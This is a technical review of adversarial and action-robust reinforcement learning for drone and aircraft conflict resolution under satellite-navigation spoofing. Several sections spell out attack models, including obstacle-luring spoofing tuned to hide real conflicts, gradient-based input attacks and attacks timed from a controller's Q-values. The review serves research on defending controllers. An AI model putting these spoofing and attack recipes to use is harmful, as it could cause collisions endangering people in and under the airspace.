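# Action-robust reinforcement learning against spoofing in aircraft conflict resolution

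## How learned controllers keep aircraft apart, and what they rely on

Action-robust reinforcement learning trains automatic controllers to cope with interference in their own commands. During training, a second learned program, the adversary, controls part of every command and learns to make the outcome worse, so the controller must learn to perform well despite it. Researchers have applied the method to conflict resolution, the task of changing an aircraft's speed, heading or height to keep it clear of other traffic. They want the controller to withstand spoofing, in which an attacker sends counterfeit satellite-navigation signals that cause a receiver to compute a false position.

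Training a controller to handle either tampered commands or false positions may not help it handle the other. Whether it does depends on where the controller gets its information, how it uses that information and how it learned to do so.

### Three layers of conflict management

In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) define an air traffic conflict as a predicted breach of the minimum separation within a set look-ahead time. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft actually come closer than the minimum, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a still closer approach. The distances depend on the type of traffic. Aziz and Wei use 5 nautical miles and 500 feet. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study delivery drones in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned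 Aerial Systems*. They penalise any approach within 500 m and count an NMAC below 100 m.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) divides collision prevention into three layers. The first is strategic conflict management, which happens mostly before departure, when planners organise the airspace, balance demand against capacity and sequence the flows of traffic. The second is separation provision, which deals in flight with conflicts that planning has not removed. It is a repeating cycle of detecting a conflict from the aircraft's current positions and predicted paths, choosing a solution, carrying it out and monitoring whether it works. The last is collision avoidance, which airliners handle with systems such as the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. ICAO does not let designers count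 collision avoidance when they calculate how safe separation provision is, so separation provision has to be safe enough by itself.

Learned controllers belong in the second layer, which the drone literature also calls tactical deconfliction. Drones largely lack this layer. In the NASA memorandum *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) describe drone traffic management as mainly a planning service and detect-and-avoid equipment as a close-range safeguard, with a gap between them. They also found no basis in current regulations for authorising an operator to rely on automation for separation. The controllers described here are therefore research systems, and their results come from simulators.

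### The control loop

A separation controller repeats the same short loop throughout the flight, every three seconds in the simulation that Sharifi and colleagues ran.

1. A satellite-navigation receiver on each aircraft computes the aircraft's position and speed.
2. The aircraft broadcasts these values to others nearby.
3. Each aircraft combines its own values with the broadcasts it has received. The result is its observation.
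4. The policy, a learned rule, turns the observation into an action, for instance "slow down".
5. The flight controller carries out the action, every aircraft moves, and the new true positions start the loop again.

The two relevant broadcast systems are Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), which is established in aviation, and Remote ID, its counterpart for small drones. Sharifi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires drones to broadcast their identity, location, altitude and speed through Remote ID.

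The broadcasts are a weak point because they are not independent measurements. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) point out that radar verifies the positions of commercial aircraft, while a drone's Remote ID message only repeats what its own GPS receiver computed. In their model, each drone's observation is a table with one row for itself and one for each of up to five neighbours. Each row holds six numbers: two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the previous action. Bad satellite signals across an area can corrupt every row at once, including the drone's own. Even without an attacker, signal reflections off buildings produce errors of 10 to 60 m in city streets.

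Most designs assume that aircraft receive accurate position data. Aziz and Wei explicitly assume ADS-B and error-free communications, and Sharifi and colleagues give each aircraft correct data about its neighbours. Sharifi and colleagues mention onboard radar, which would provide a second source of data, as an option for one of their two fleets, but in their simulation it only changes how far an aircraft can detect others.

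### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy picks an action, the simulator moves the aircraft, and a single number, the reward, scores the result. The state is the true situation at a given moment, and the observation is what the aircraft's data show. Papers that assume perfect information use the two terms interchangeably. Under spoofing, the observation can differ from the state, so it matters which one the reward depends on. Zongo and colleagues compute the reward from the true positions, reasoning that collisions happen in the real airspace whatever the data show.

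Their reward, for example, gives no penalty for a neighbour more than 500 m away. The penalty grows steadily from 0 to 0.08 as the distance falls from 500 m to 100 m, and a further penalty of 1 applies inside 100 m. Changing speed also carries a small penalty, which discourages needless manoeuvres.

Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

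The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Zongo and colleagues use 0.99, which gives a reward 100 steps away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. A controller with this discount therefore has reason to slow down well before a crossing point.

Nobody knows the return in advance, so most methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The critic can estimate the return that follows from a state, written $V(s)$, or the return that follows from taking a particular action in that state, written $Q(s,a)$.

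Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) suits actions that are continuous numbers, such as a turn of 7.3 degrees. Its policy $\pi$ gives exactly one action for each observation, and training adds random noise so that the controller also tries others. The algorithm stores every experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. For each experience, it compares the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ with a target, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, $r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \pi'(s'))$. It then adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the difference, called the temporal-difference error. $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slowly updated copies of the critic and policy networks, used so that the target changes slowly. The algorithm also adjusts the policy's weights to raise $Q(s, \pi(s))$. Because the policy learns about the reward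 only through the critic, its quality depends on the critic's accuracy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gives probabilities instead, for example 30% for slowing down, 60% for holding speed and 10% for speeding up. It flies a batch of episodes with the current policy and works out an advantage $A$ for each action taken, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. The danger is that one lucky batch drags the policy too far, so PPO limits the credit for any single update. With $\rho$ as the new probability of the action divided by the old one, it maximises the average of

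$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big).$$

If slowing down had a 30% probability and turned out well, raising that probability above 36% does not improve the objective any further. The algorithm then discards the batch and simulates a new one with the updated policy. This requires more simulation than replaying old data, as DDPG does, but makes training steadier.

### One learner or many

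Research on spoofed conflict resolution has grown from two quite different set-ups, the first of which trains a single drone. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) use DDPG to train the drone to reach a fixed destination while avoiding a moving obstacle, which may represent another aircraft. The drone receives the obstacle's position and velocity through ADS-B. Its observation consists of the direction and distance to the goal and to the nearest obstacle, along with the obstacle's velocity.

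The policy in this design steers the aircraft indirectly, by setting three parameters of a path planner. The planner treats the route as a streamline in a fluid that flows towards the destination and around the obstacle. The parameters shape this flow, which the planner uses to calculate the next position. The reward favours short paths and penalises entering the obstacle's sphere or a threat zone around it. Panda and Guo train the policy with one obstacle that follows a preset path in the horizontal plane, then test it with four obstacles.

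In the second set-up, many aircraft share one policy. Zongo and colleagues simulate drones on two routes of about 10 km that cross once and later merge. All the drones have the same dynamics and run the same policy, each using its own observation, and they can only slow down, hold speed or speed up in steps of 2.57 m/s. PPO trains the policy on the drones' pooled experience. They fly without a central computer. Sharifi and colleagues adapt this set-up for competing companies, which would not share their software. Each of two fleets has its own policy, shared by all its aircraft, and the two policies train separately in the same airspace.

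The single-drone design is only partly a multi-aircraft problem, because its obstacles follow preset paths whatever the drone does. Real aircraft respond to one another, which creates two difficulties that Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022) describe in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*. First, the next state depends on what all the aircraft do at once, so while the others are still learning, the environment changes in ways that no single aircraft's behaviour explains. Second, a manoeuvre that helps one aircraft can put its neighbour in a worse position.

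Spoofing widens the difference between the single-drone design and shared airspace. In the single-drone design, a false position misleads only the drone, and the obstacles do not react. In shared airspace, several aircraft may respond to the same false broadcast, and their neighbours then respond to them. A good result with four obstacles is evidence that a drone can avoid moving objects when its data is bad, but it provides little evidence about such chains of reactions. Panda and Guo leave the extension to several drones for future work.

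### Where an attacker can intervene

Panda and Guo classify attacks by which part of the reinforcement learning loop they alter: the state, the action, the model or the reward.

Spoofing attacks the policy's observations by falsifying position data before it reaches the policy. The aircraft still respond normally to commands, but the policy chooses those commands based on false positions for one or more of them.

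An attack on the action changes the command after the policy has chosen it correctly from correct data but before the aircraft executes it, for instance through a compromised control link. Action-robust training simulates this kind of attack. The training may also help against false position data, since that too changes the action the aircraft takes, but in that case the policy itself chooses the wrong action because its data is wrong.

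The third vulnerability is in the dynamics, which determine how the aircraft's next true position follows from its command. An unexpectedly heavy load or a damaged motor has the same effect as sabotage, because the right command produces the wrong motion. Much of the older theory of robust control places uncertainty in the dynamics. Zongo and colleagues deliberately place it in the observation instead, because a spoofed drone still responds to commands as its designers intended.

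The controller uses the reward only while it is learning. An attacker who corrupts the reward during training can make the controller learn a bad policy, but corrupting it later has no effect unless the controller keeps learning in service.

### Performance without an attacker

Learned conflict resolution did not initially outperform conventional methods. In 2022 Ribeiro and colleagues compared a learned controller with an established geometric method, which computes an avoiding manoeuvre directly from the aircraft's positions and velocities. The geometric method had fewer losses of separation overall, but the learned controller tended to act earlier, while intruders were still far away.

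Recent results are better. Sharifi and colleagues flew 20 simulated drones over Frisco, a suburb in the Dallas area, on four routes with two merging points and an intersection, and evaluated their PPO-based controllers over 300 episodes. When one fleet had slower aircraft with a shorter sensing range, 97.75% of the drones completed their missions without an NMAC. With identical aircraft the figure was 98.95%. The comparison was with a rule-based controller that the authors had strengthened to make the contest fair:

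| Fleets | Controller | NMACs per episode | Mean mission time, fleet A / fleet B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different aircraft | Rule-based | 0.77 | 5.88 / 7.13 |
| Different aircraft | Learned | 0.22 | 7.23 / 8.94 |
| Identical aircraft | Rule-based | 0.53 | 5.05 / 5.05 |
| Identical aircraft | Learned | 0.30 | 7.42 / 7.54 |

The learned controllers give up speed for part of their gain in safety. With identical aircraft, they took almost 50% longer to deliver. The remaining risk is still not small. Each NMAC involves two drones, so 0.22 per episode of 20 flights means that about one flight in 45 ended in one. The test scenarios deliberately concentrated traffic in bottlenecks, so the rate would presumably be lower in ordinary traffic.

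It is unclear where the remaining near mid-air collisions (NMACs) happen, because Sharifi and colleagues write that most occur at the merging points, but their figures for the two different fleets show all of them at the intersection. When a learned fleet with the stronger aircraft met a rule-based fleet with the weaker ones, NMACs fell to 0.006 per episode, far below the rate for two learned fleets. This is probably because fixed rules are easier to adapt to than another policy that is still changing, which is the moving-target problem that Ribeiro and colleagues describe.

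Other 2026 studies report similar results. Aziz and Wei were concerned that a policy trained on one airspace layout would fail in another, so they trained theirs on automatically generated layouts with varying crossing angles and traffic densities. They report near-zero NMAC rates on fixed routes and in open airspace. Zongo and colleagues found almost no NMACs over 100 episodes when observations were accurate, with both their ordinary PPO policy and the one they had trained to withstand false positions.

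## How false positions create or hide a conflict

Separation depends on the relative positions of aircraft, so the harm from a false position also depends on the errors in the other aircraft's positions. Some errors cancel out, while others create a false conflict or hide a real one.

### The error between two aircraft

Suppose aircraft $i$ is at $p_i$ but reports $p_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the error in its position, and aircraft $j$ likewise reports $p_j + b_j$. A controller that subtracts one report from the other gets

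$$(p_i + b_i) - (p_j + b_j) = (p_i - p_j) + (b_i - b_j).$$

The first bracket on the right is the true relative position, and the second is the error in it. If a spoofer shifts both reported positions 200 m to the east, $b_i$ equals $b_j$, so the error is zero and the two aircraft still have correct data about each other. But their positions relative to the ground are wrong, so each will fly 200 m west of its intended route, perhaps into a building or another operator's corridor. An aircraft outside the spoofer's reach will also compute the wrong relative position for both of them.

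Unequal errors affect the apparent separation between two drones. Zongo and colleagues let the false data in their simulation shift each position coordinate by up to 60 m, a limit they chose from reported satellite-navigation errors in cities. If one drone's position is 60 m too far east and the other's is 60 m too far west, their relative position is wrong by 120 m, which is more than the 100 m that defines an NMAC. If they also have opposite 60 m errors in the north–south direction, the total error is $120\sqrt{2}$, or about 170 m, so the drones could collide while the data show them 170 m apart. If an attacker can falsify only one of the two positions, the largest error is about 85 m, so a collision would still look like an NMAC.

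The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Suppose two drones are flying at 20 m/s, the cruising speed in that simulation, one eastbound and one northbound. Each is 600 m from the point where their routes cross, so they will collide in 30 seconds. The eastbound drone's reported position is 60 m too far east and 60 m too far north, and the northbound drone's is 60 m too far west and 60 m too far south. Projecting these reported positions forward gives a closest approach of 170 m, so the drones appear to miss each other clearly.

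If only the north–south errors are reversed, the total error is still 170 m, but the data again predict a direct hit, six seconds too early. This happens because only the part of the error at right angles to the drones' relative velocity changes the predicted miss distance, while the part along the relative velocity changes the predicted time. An attacker who wants to hide a conflict therefore has to shift the reported position in the right direction. A random error of the same size will often change the predicted miss distance much less.

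Errors in speed and heading shift a drone's predicted position further as the look-ahead time grows. Zongo and colleagues also allow errors of 2 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in heading. Over 30 seconds, for a drone flying at 20 m/s, the speed error shifts the predicted position by 60 m and the heading error by about 52 m, and either can matter as much as a false position.

### False alarms and hidden conflicts

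A false position can cause a false alarm, where the data show a conflict that does not exist, or a hidden conflict, where the data show enough room between aircraft that are on course to come too close. An error of 120 m along the line between two drones can make a distance of 210 m appear to be 90 m, or a distance of 90 m appear to be 210 m.

Hidden conflicts are the more direct danger, because the controller has little reason to act. In the reward that Zongo and colleagues use, the drone's penalty per step is about 1.08 for a neighbour at a true distance of 90 m and about 0.06 for one at 210 m. A policy trained on accurate data has therefore learned to treat a reported 210 m as a minor risk, even when the true distance is 90 m.

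It is still a concern because the penalty starts at 500 m. Keeping wide margins partly protects a controller even if it doesn't detect the false positions. If the relative error never exceeds 170 m, keeping every reported distance above 270 m guarantees a true distance above 100 m. However, wide margins slow traffic wherever routes meet.

False alarms can also cause trouble in shared airspace, even though they only make the controller more cautious. Suppose two drones fly the same route at 20 m/s, 30 seconds apart, which puts 600 m between them. A false alarm about a conflict ahead makes the first drone slow to 7.5 m/s, the minimum speed in the simulation. The second drone then closes the gap at 12.5 m/s and will be within 100 m after 40 seconds unless it slows down too. With accurate data, it should have plenty of time to do so.

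One false position can create a false conflict between one pair of aircraft and hide a real one between another. If one drone is following another toward crossing traffic, and the leading drone's reported position is ahead of its true position, the leading drone appears closer to the traffic and farther from the following drone than it is. The leading drone brakes for a conflict that does not exist, and the following drone responds late to the real conflict that the braking creates.

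### Simulated spoofing

Spoofing gives an aircraft false position data that look usable. Jamming instead drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver can no longer compute a position, and the aircraft's systems can respond to the loss. Zongo and colleagues cite field demonstrations in which attempts to spoof drones succeeded 5 to 40% of the time. Those rates do not indicate how often anyone attacks aircraft in service.

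Simulations of conflict resolution usually leave out the radio signals and change the computed position directly. The simplest change is a constant bias, which adds the same offset $b$ to the position throughout the flight. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, apply one in the single-drone design. With $P$ as the drone's position, $P_g$ as its goal, and $P_{\text{obs}}$ and $v_{\text{obs}}$ as the position and velocity of an obstacle, the drone's observation is

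$$\{\,P_g - P,\;\; P_{\text{obs}} - P,\;\; v_{\text{obs}}\,\}.$$

If only the drone's own position is false, replacing $P$ with $P + b$ changes the first two entries by $-b$ and leaves the third correct. An obstacle in the direction of the bias seems nearer than it is, and one in the opposite direction seems farther away. A constant bias thus produces false alarms on one side and hides conflicts on the other. The goal also appears shifted, so a drone that steers until its data show it at the destination will miss it by the length of $b$.

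A second model makes the error grow. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025), a paper by Panda and Guo, moves the reported position gradually from the true one towards a target that the attacker has chosen. A weight that rises from 0 to 1 controls the shift:

$$w_t = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{t - t_{\text{start}}}{T_{\text{drift}}}\right).$$

If the false position drifts over 50 seconds to a target that stays 100 m from the true position, the error grows by 2 m every second. This is harder to notice than a 100 m jump, and the controller faces a slowly worsening problem instead of a sudden one.

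The third model is built to hide conflicts. Panda and colleagues call it obstacle-luring spoofing, and it chooses the direction of the error afresh at every step. It first computes the direction that points from the nearest obstacle to the drone, then sets the bias it is aiming for along that direction:

$$u_t = \frac{P_t - P_{\text{obs},t}}{\lVert P_t - P_{\text{obs},t} \rVert}, \qquad b^{*}_t = \zeta\, u_t.$$

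The constant $\zeta$ is the largest shift allowed, which was 8 m in the tests. The error lies along the line between the drone and the obstacle, so the obstacle seems farther away by the full size of the error. The fluid-flow planner that moves the drone bends the path less around an obstacle that seems farther away, so the drone passes closer to it.

The applied bias cannot jump straight to $b^{*}_t$. The model limits how fast the bias changes and how fast that rate itself changes, so the false path remains smooth. It also switches the attack on only near an obstacle, using a factor that depends on the true distance $d$:

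$$g = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(1 - \frac{d - d_s}{d_a - d_s},\; 0,\; 1\right).$$

The factor is 0 beyond the activation distance $d_a$, rises steadily as the drone approaches, and reaches 1 at the safety distance $d_s$. The drone's data are therefore accurate for most of the flight and become false just when the drone needs them to avoid a collision.

The limits on the bias allow it to change only gradually. As the drone passes the obstacle, the direction away from the obstacle turns by up to 180 degrees, and the bias lags behind. For a while, the old bias may point towards the obstacle and make it seem nearer than it is, so an attack that hid a conflict as the drone approached can cause a false alarm after it passes.

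### Attacks computed from the controller's network

In the other family of attacks, the attacker uses the controller's neural network to find the small change to its inputs that would do the most harm. The attacker finds this change from the gradient, which shows how a slight increase in each input would affect the output. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's weights, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

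Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, use the one-step version, known as the fast gradient sign method. It replaces the observation $x$ with

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big).$$

The loss $J$ is low when the network scores its best action far above the others, so raising $J$ narrows that gap. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any input may change. The method changes each input by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of $J$ with respect to that input.

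Small changes to the inputs can do damage because they all push the loss up. To a first approximation, the attack raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. The controller that Wang and colleagues attacked has 20 inputs. If the loss had a gradient of 1 with respect to each input, the attack would raise it by $20\varepsilon$. The effects of random changes of the same size would partly cancel, typically shifting the loss by about $4.5\varepsilon$. Testing a controller with random noise can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

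The approximation becomes worse as $\varepsilon$ grows, because the gradient at the starting point may no longer hold at the end of a large step. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking $N$ smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. In the form that Panda and colleagues use,

$$\Phi_{n+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\!\left[\Phi_n + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\Phi_n} \mathcal{L}_\pi\big)\right],$$

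where $\Phi_n$ is the observation after $n$ steps and $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the policy's loss. The projection, Proj, moves the result back to the nearest permitted observation if a step has left the valid range or exceeded the budget. Despite its name, the method climbs the loss here, since the attacker wants the policy to do badly. The Frank-Wolfe attack, a relative of this method, avoids the projection by always stepping towards a point inside the permitted set.

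Gradient attacks do not closely resemble spoofing. With one obstacle, the drone's observation contains nine numbers, and projected gradient descent can change all nine independently. A spoofer who falsifies only the drone's own position controls three numbers, the components of $b$, and has to shift the goal and the obstacle by the same amount. The inputs to Wang and colleagues' controller also include the destination's coordinates, which an operator would normally store on board and satellite signals do not affect.

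This extra freedom makes a gradient attack a hard test for a given $\varepsilon$, but a spoofing attack can be at least as hard because a spoofer can produce a large, lasting offset outside that budget. Good results against small gradient attacks are therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle a constant bias of 60 m.

### What each attacker must know

The simulated attacks differ greatly in the information they require.

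| Attack | False data | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | The same offset throughout the flight | Nothing about the controller or the traffic |
| Drift towards a target | An offset that grows over a set time | The drone's true position |
| Obstacle-luring drift | An offset pointing away from the nearest obstacle | The true positions of the drone and the obstacle, continuously |
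| One-step sign method | Every input changed by $\varepsilon$ | The full observation and the network's weights |
| Projected gradient descent | Inputs changed in several small steps | The same, with time for several gradient calculations |

A white-box attacker has full access to the network, a grey-box attacker has partial access, and a black-box attacker has none. The first three attacks are black-box and the last two are white-box as written, so an operator might hope to prevent the last two by keeping the network secret.

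An attacker may not need access to the real controller. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes experiments in strategy games in which attacks computed against one kind of policy also worked on policies trained with different algorithms, including PPO. Some of the transferred attacks had to be applied more often to be effective, but they still sharply reduced the victims' returns. An attacker could therefore train a substitute controller, compute an attack against it, and use that attack on the real one. Another method in the survey learns to steer a victim's behaviour without access to its policy. It beat other black-box attacks on most tasks in simulated driving and robotic manipulation, where random perturbations did not give similar control.

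Wu and colleagues cite an experiment, not involving aircraft, in which a single constant perturbation degraded performance more than a new one for each observation. This suggests that an attacker who can manage only a steady bias could still be effective. In another experiment, researchers estimated how much each input contributed to the total reward and altered only the most influential ones, which did more damage than random attacks. The equivalent in air traffic would be to falsify the position of the aircraft that most affects the other aircraft's decisions. None of this evidence comes from conflict resolution, so it is uncertain how well attacks transfer between separation controllers.

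### Early tests on an undefended controller

Wang and colleagues described their 2022 study as the first to examine how vulnerable learned air traffic controllers are to adversarial inputs. Its simulator is simple by current standards. One learning aircraft crosses a two-dimensional airspace to a random destination, while 3 to 25 others fly fixed routes at constant speed. At each step, the learning aircraft chooses one of nine combinations of speed change (faster, slower or none) and heading change (left, right or none).

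The controller uses deep Q-networks, which estimate the return $Q$ for every action on a fixed list. Most such controllers use one network for both safety and efficiency, but Wang and colleagues trained two. The safety network learns from a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.5 for a conflict. The goal network learns from a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a small penalty for every step. The controller rules out actions with a safety value below a threshold, then adds the two estimates for each remaining action and takes the one with the highest total.

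Wang and colleagues tested the controller without an attack in 500 cases with ten routes, giving it data on only the three nearest aircraft. Collisions occurred in 2.0% of cases, against 15.0% for an ordinary deep Q-network that received data on every aircraft. The controller was slower, averaging 316 steps against the network's 203.

The separation let Wang and colleagues attack each part separately. A safety-oriented attack computes the gradient from the safety network, and a goal-oriented attack computes it from the goal network. When they applied the safety-oriented attack at every step, collisions and conflicts increased while flight times hardly changed. The goal-oriented attack lengthened flights and made more of them run out of time, but it also increased collisions and conflicts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to aircraft meeting more traffic when they wander for longer. So an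 attack can endanger an aircraft without affecting its judgement of safety, by keeping it from its destination. Spoofing could have the same effect by misplacing the destination relative to the aircraft.

They then asked how often the attacker needs to act. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 and the timing left to chance, the goal-oriented attack lengthened flights significantly only when it hit more than half of the steps. A better-timed attack picks the steps at which the choice of action matters most. It converts the Q-values into probabilities and subtracts the smallest from the largest:

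$$p(x) = \max_u \frac{e^{Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(x,k)}} \;-\; \min_u \frac{e^{Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(x,k)}}.$$

The attacker strikes only when $p$, the gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities, exceeds a threshold. If all nine actions are equally safe, each has a probability of one ninth and $p$ is 0, so an attack would achieve little. If one action has a safety value of 0 and each of the other eight has a value of −1, which means a near-certain collision, $p$ is about 0.16.

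According to Wang and colleagues, timed attacks on 25% of the steps raised the collision rate as much as attacking every step. Attacking 10% was enough to match the full attack's effect on conflicts, flight time and running out of time. However, the caption to their goal-oriented comparison describes timed and random attacks as performing the same, so the evidence that timing helps is clearest for the safety-oriented attack. Obstacle-luring drift similarly leaves the data unchanged until an obstacle is near, but its timing is based on distance and requires no access to the network.

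The timed attack markedly affected only the best of the four controllers compared. The paper attributes this to the attack's use of the victim's own Q-values to decide when to strike, since the best controller has the most accurate ones. It concludes that designers should make such a controller's decisions explainable but hide its internal structure from users. The result does not show that better controllers are easier to attack in general. The weaker ones collided in more than 10% of the ten-route cases even without interference, and an attacker who timed strikes by distance instead of Q-values would not depend on the accuracy of the victim's estimates.

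### Newer tests

Panda and colleagues tested a DDPG controller, trained without an adversary, against constant bias and against drift that steers the drone toward obstacles. They ran 100 episodes at each traffic density and counted a mission as successful if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps.

Under constant bias, the undefended controller often failed, meaning that it ran out of time. It completed more missions than the best of the existing robust methods in the comparison, which completed about 20 to 24%, but considerably fewer than the paper's new method, which completed 99 to 100%. Panda and colleagues warn against reading the success rate as a measure of safety, since a drone can reach its destination after passing too close to an obstacle, or run out of time without endangering anyone. The frequent failures fit the geometry, since a constant bias misplaces the goal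 for the entire flight.

Drift that lured drones toward obstacles rarely stopped them from arriving, but it made their routes inefficient. The undefended controller's rewards ranked in the middle of those compared. Panda and colleagues also compared the smallest clearance in the drone's data with the smallest true clearance. The difference measures how far the attack misled the drone, but it doesn't count hidden conflicts, because a drone that passes an obstacle at 22 m while its data show 30 m has been misled but is still safe.

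Zongo and colleagues provide the clearest figures on safety, because they count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in shared airspace. Their attack uses a one-step sign method to falsify each observation with probability $R$. The undefended policy had almost no NMACs until $R$ reached about 0.25. Beyond that, the number rose steeply, reaching about 18 per episode at $R = 0.95$.

The tolerance at low rates is weak evidence that the drone could withstand sustained spoofing. False observations occur independently in this test, so at $R = 0.25$ the chance that a given run of four observations is entirely false is only 0.4%. The drone nearly always gets accurate data again within a few steps and can correct a bad manoeuvre before it matters. It could not do this against a spoofer who holds a steady bias. Panda and colleagues test lasting bias, but only with a single drone, so neither study measures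 its effect on undefended controllers in traffic that responds.

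## Training against an adversary that shares control

The agent is the controller that will eventually fly. During training, the adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so the two play a zero-sum game. Training searches for the policy that does best against the most harmful adversary the agent could face, so the resulting policy depends heavily on what the adversary is able to do.

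### Separate forces or shared commands

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, against an adversary with its own means of interference. While the agent moved the robot's joints, the adversary pushed on chosen points of the body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. They reasoned that a wrong mass or friction value acts like an extra force, so a robot that copes with the worst forces should also cope with an inaccurate simulator. They alternated between training the agent against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed agent.

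Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary on each of five tasks, using different random starting points, and compared them with policies trained without one. Training with the adversary raised the average reward in four tasks and made no difference in the easiest, balancing a pole. The best policies differed less. Adversarial training raised the best reward from 5,418 to 5,854 for a two-legged walker, but lowered it slightly for the hopper, from 3,614 to 3,590. Some of the average gain therefore probably came from fewer failed training runs. The adversarially trained policies also held up better when the robots' mass or friction changed.

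Pinto and colleagues considered giving the adversary the same controls as the agent, which they compared to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They dismissed this as naive, but Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) built their method on it in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. Their adversary chooses from the agent's actions, and a single number, the adversary share $\alpha$, sets how much control it has.

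Sharing control makes the method simpler to set up but less general, because the adversary can only cause motions that some command could cause. The drones that Zongo and colleagues simulate can only change speed, so an adversary sharing their controls could not push one sideways off its route. An adversary with separate forces could, by simulating a crosswind.

### Two ways to share control

Tessler and colleagues start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. At each step, the agent's policy $\pi$ proposes an action $a_t$ and the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ proposes $b_t$. The simulator executes an action $u_t$ that depends on both.

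In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary sometimes takes over completely:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,u_t)\Big],\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha\\ b_t & \text{with probability } \alpha.\end{cases}$$

In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), it interferes a little at every step:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,u_t)\Big],\qquad u_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\, b_t.$$

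In both the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then chooses the most harmful reply. With $\alpha=0$, both become ordinary reinforcement learning. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to someone suddenly pushing a robot, and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as a robot's unexpected extra weight. For an aircraft, the equivalents would be an attacker who occasionally seizes the control link and one who slightly alters every command.

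The size of the disturbance in the NR-MDP depends on the agent's command, because the executed action equals $a_t+\alpha(b_t-a_t)$. If actions range from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the adversary can shift a command of 0 by up to 0.2 in either direction. It can lower a command of 1 by up to 0.4 but cannot raise it. The adversary can therefore weaken extreme commands, such as maximum braking, the most.

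### A one-step example

Suppose again that actions range from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, and that the reward for the executed action $u$ is $-(u-0.5)^2$. Without interference, the agent should command 0.5, which earns the maximum reward of 0.

In the NR-MDP, the adversary can move the executed action anywhere between $0.8a-0.2$ and $0.8a+0.2$. If the agent commands the target, 0.5, that range runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and the worst case misses by 0.3, for a loss of 0.09. Commanding 0.625 centers the range on the target, since $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$. The executed action then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the loss never exceeds 0.04. When nobody interferes, however, the aircraft executes 0.625 and the loss is about 0.016 instead of zero.

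In the PR-MDP, the agent has no reason to overcorrect, because its command only matters when the adversary does not take over. The expected loss is

$$0.8\,(a-0.5)^2+0.2\,(b-0.5)^2.$$

The adversary chooses $b=-1$, which gives a loss of 2.25 each time it takes over. The agent cannot affect that loss, so its best command is still 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.45.

### Why occasional takeovers change behaviour

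Over many steps, the PR-MDP does change what the agent should do, because its current action determines where the aircraft will be when the adversary next takes over. The best achievable value of a state satisfies

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big]+\alpha\min_b\big[r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big].$$

The agent picks its action as if the adversary could not interfere at this step, but the value of the next state, $v(s')$, includes the damage that later takeovers could do.

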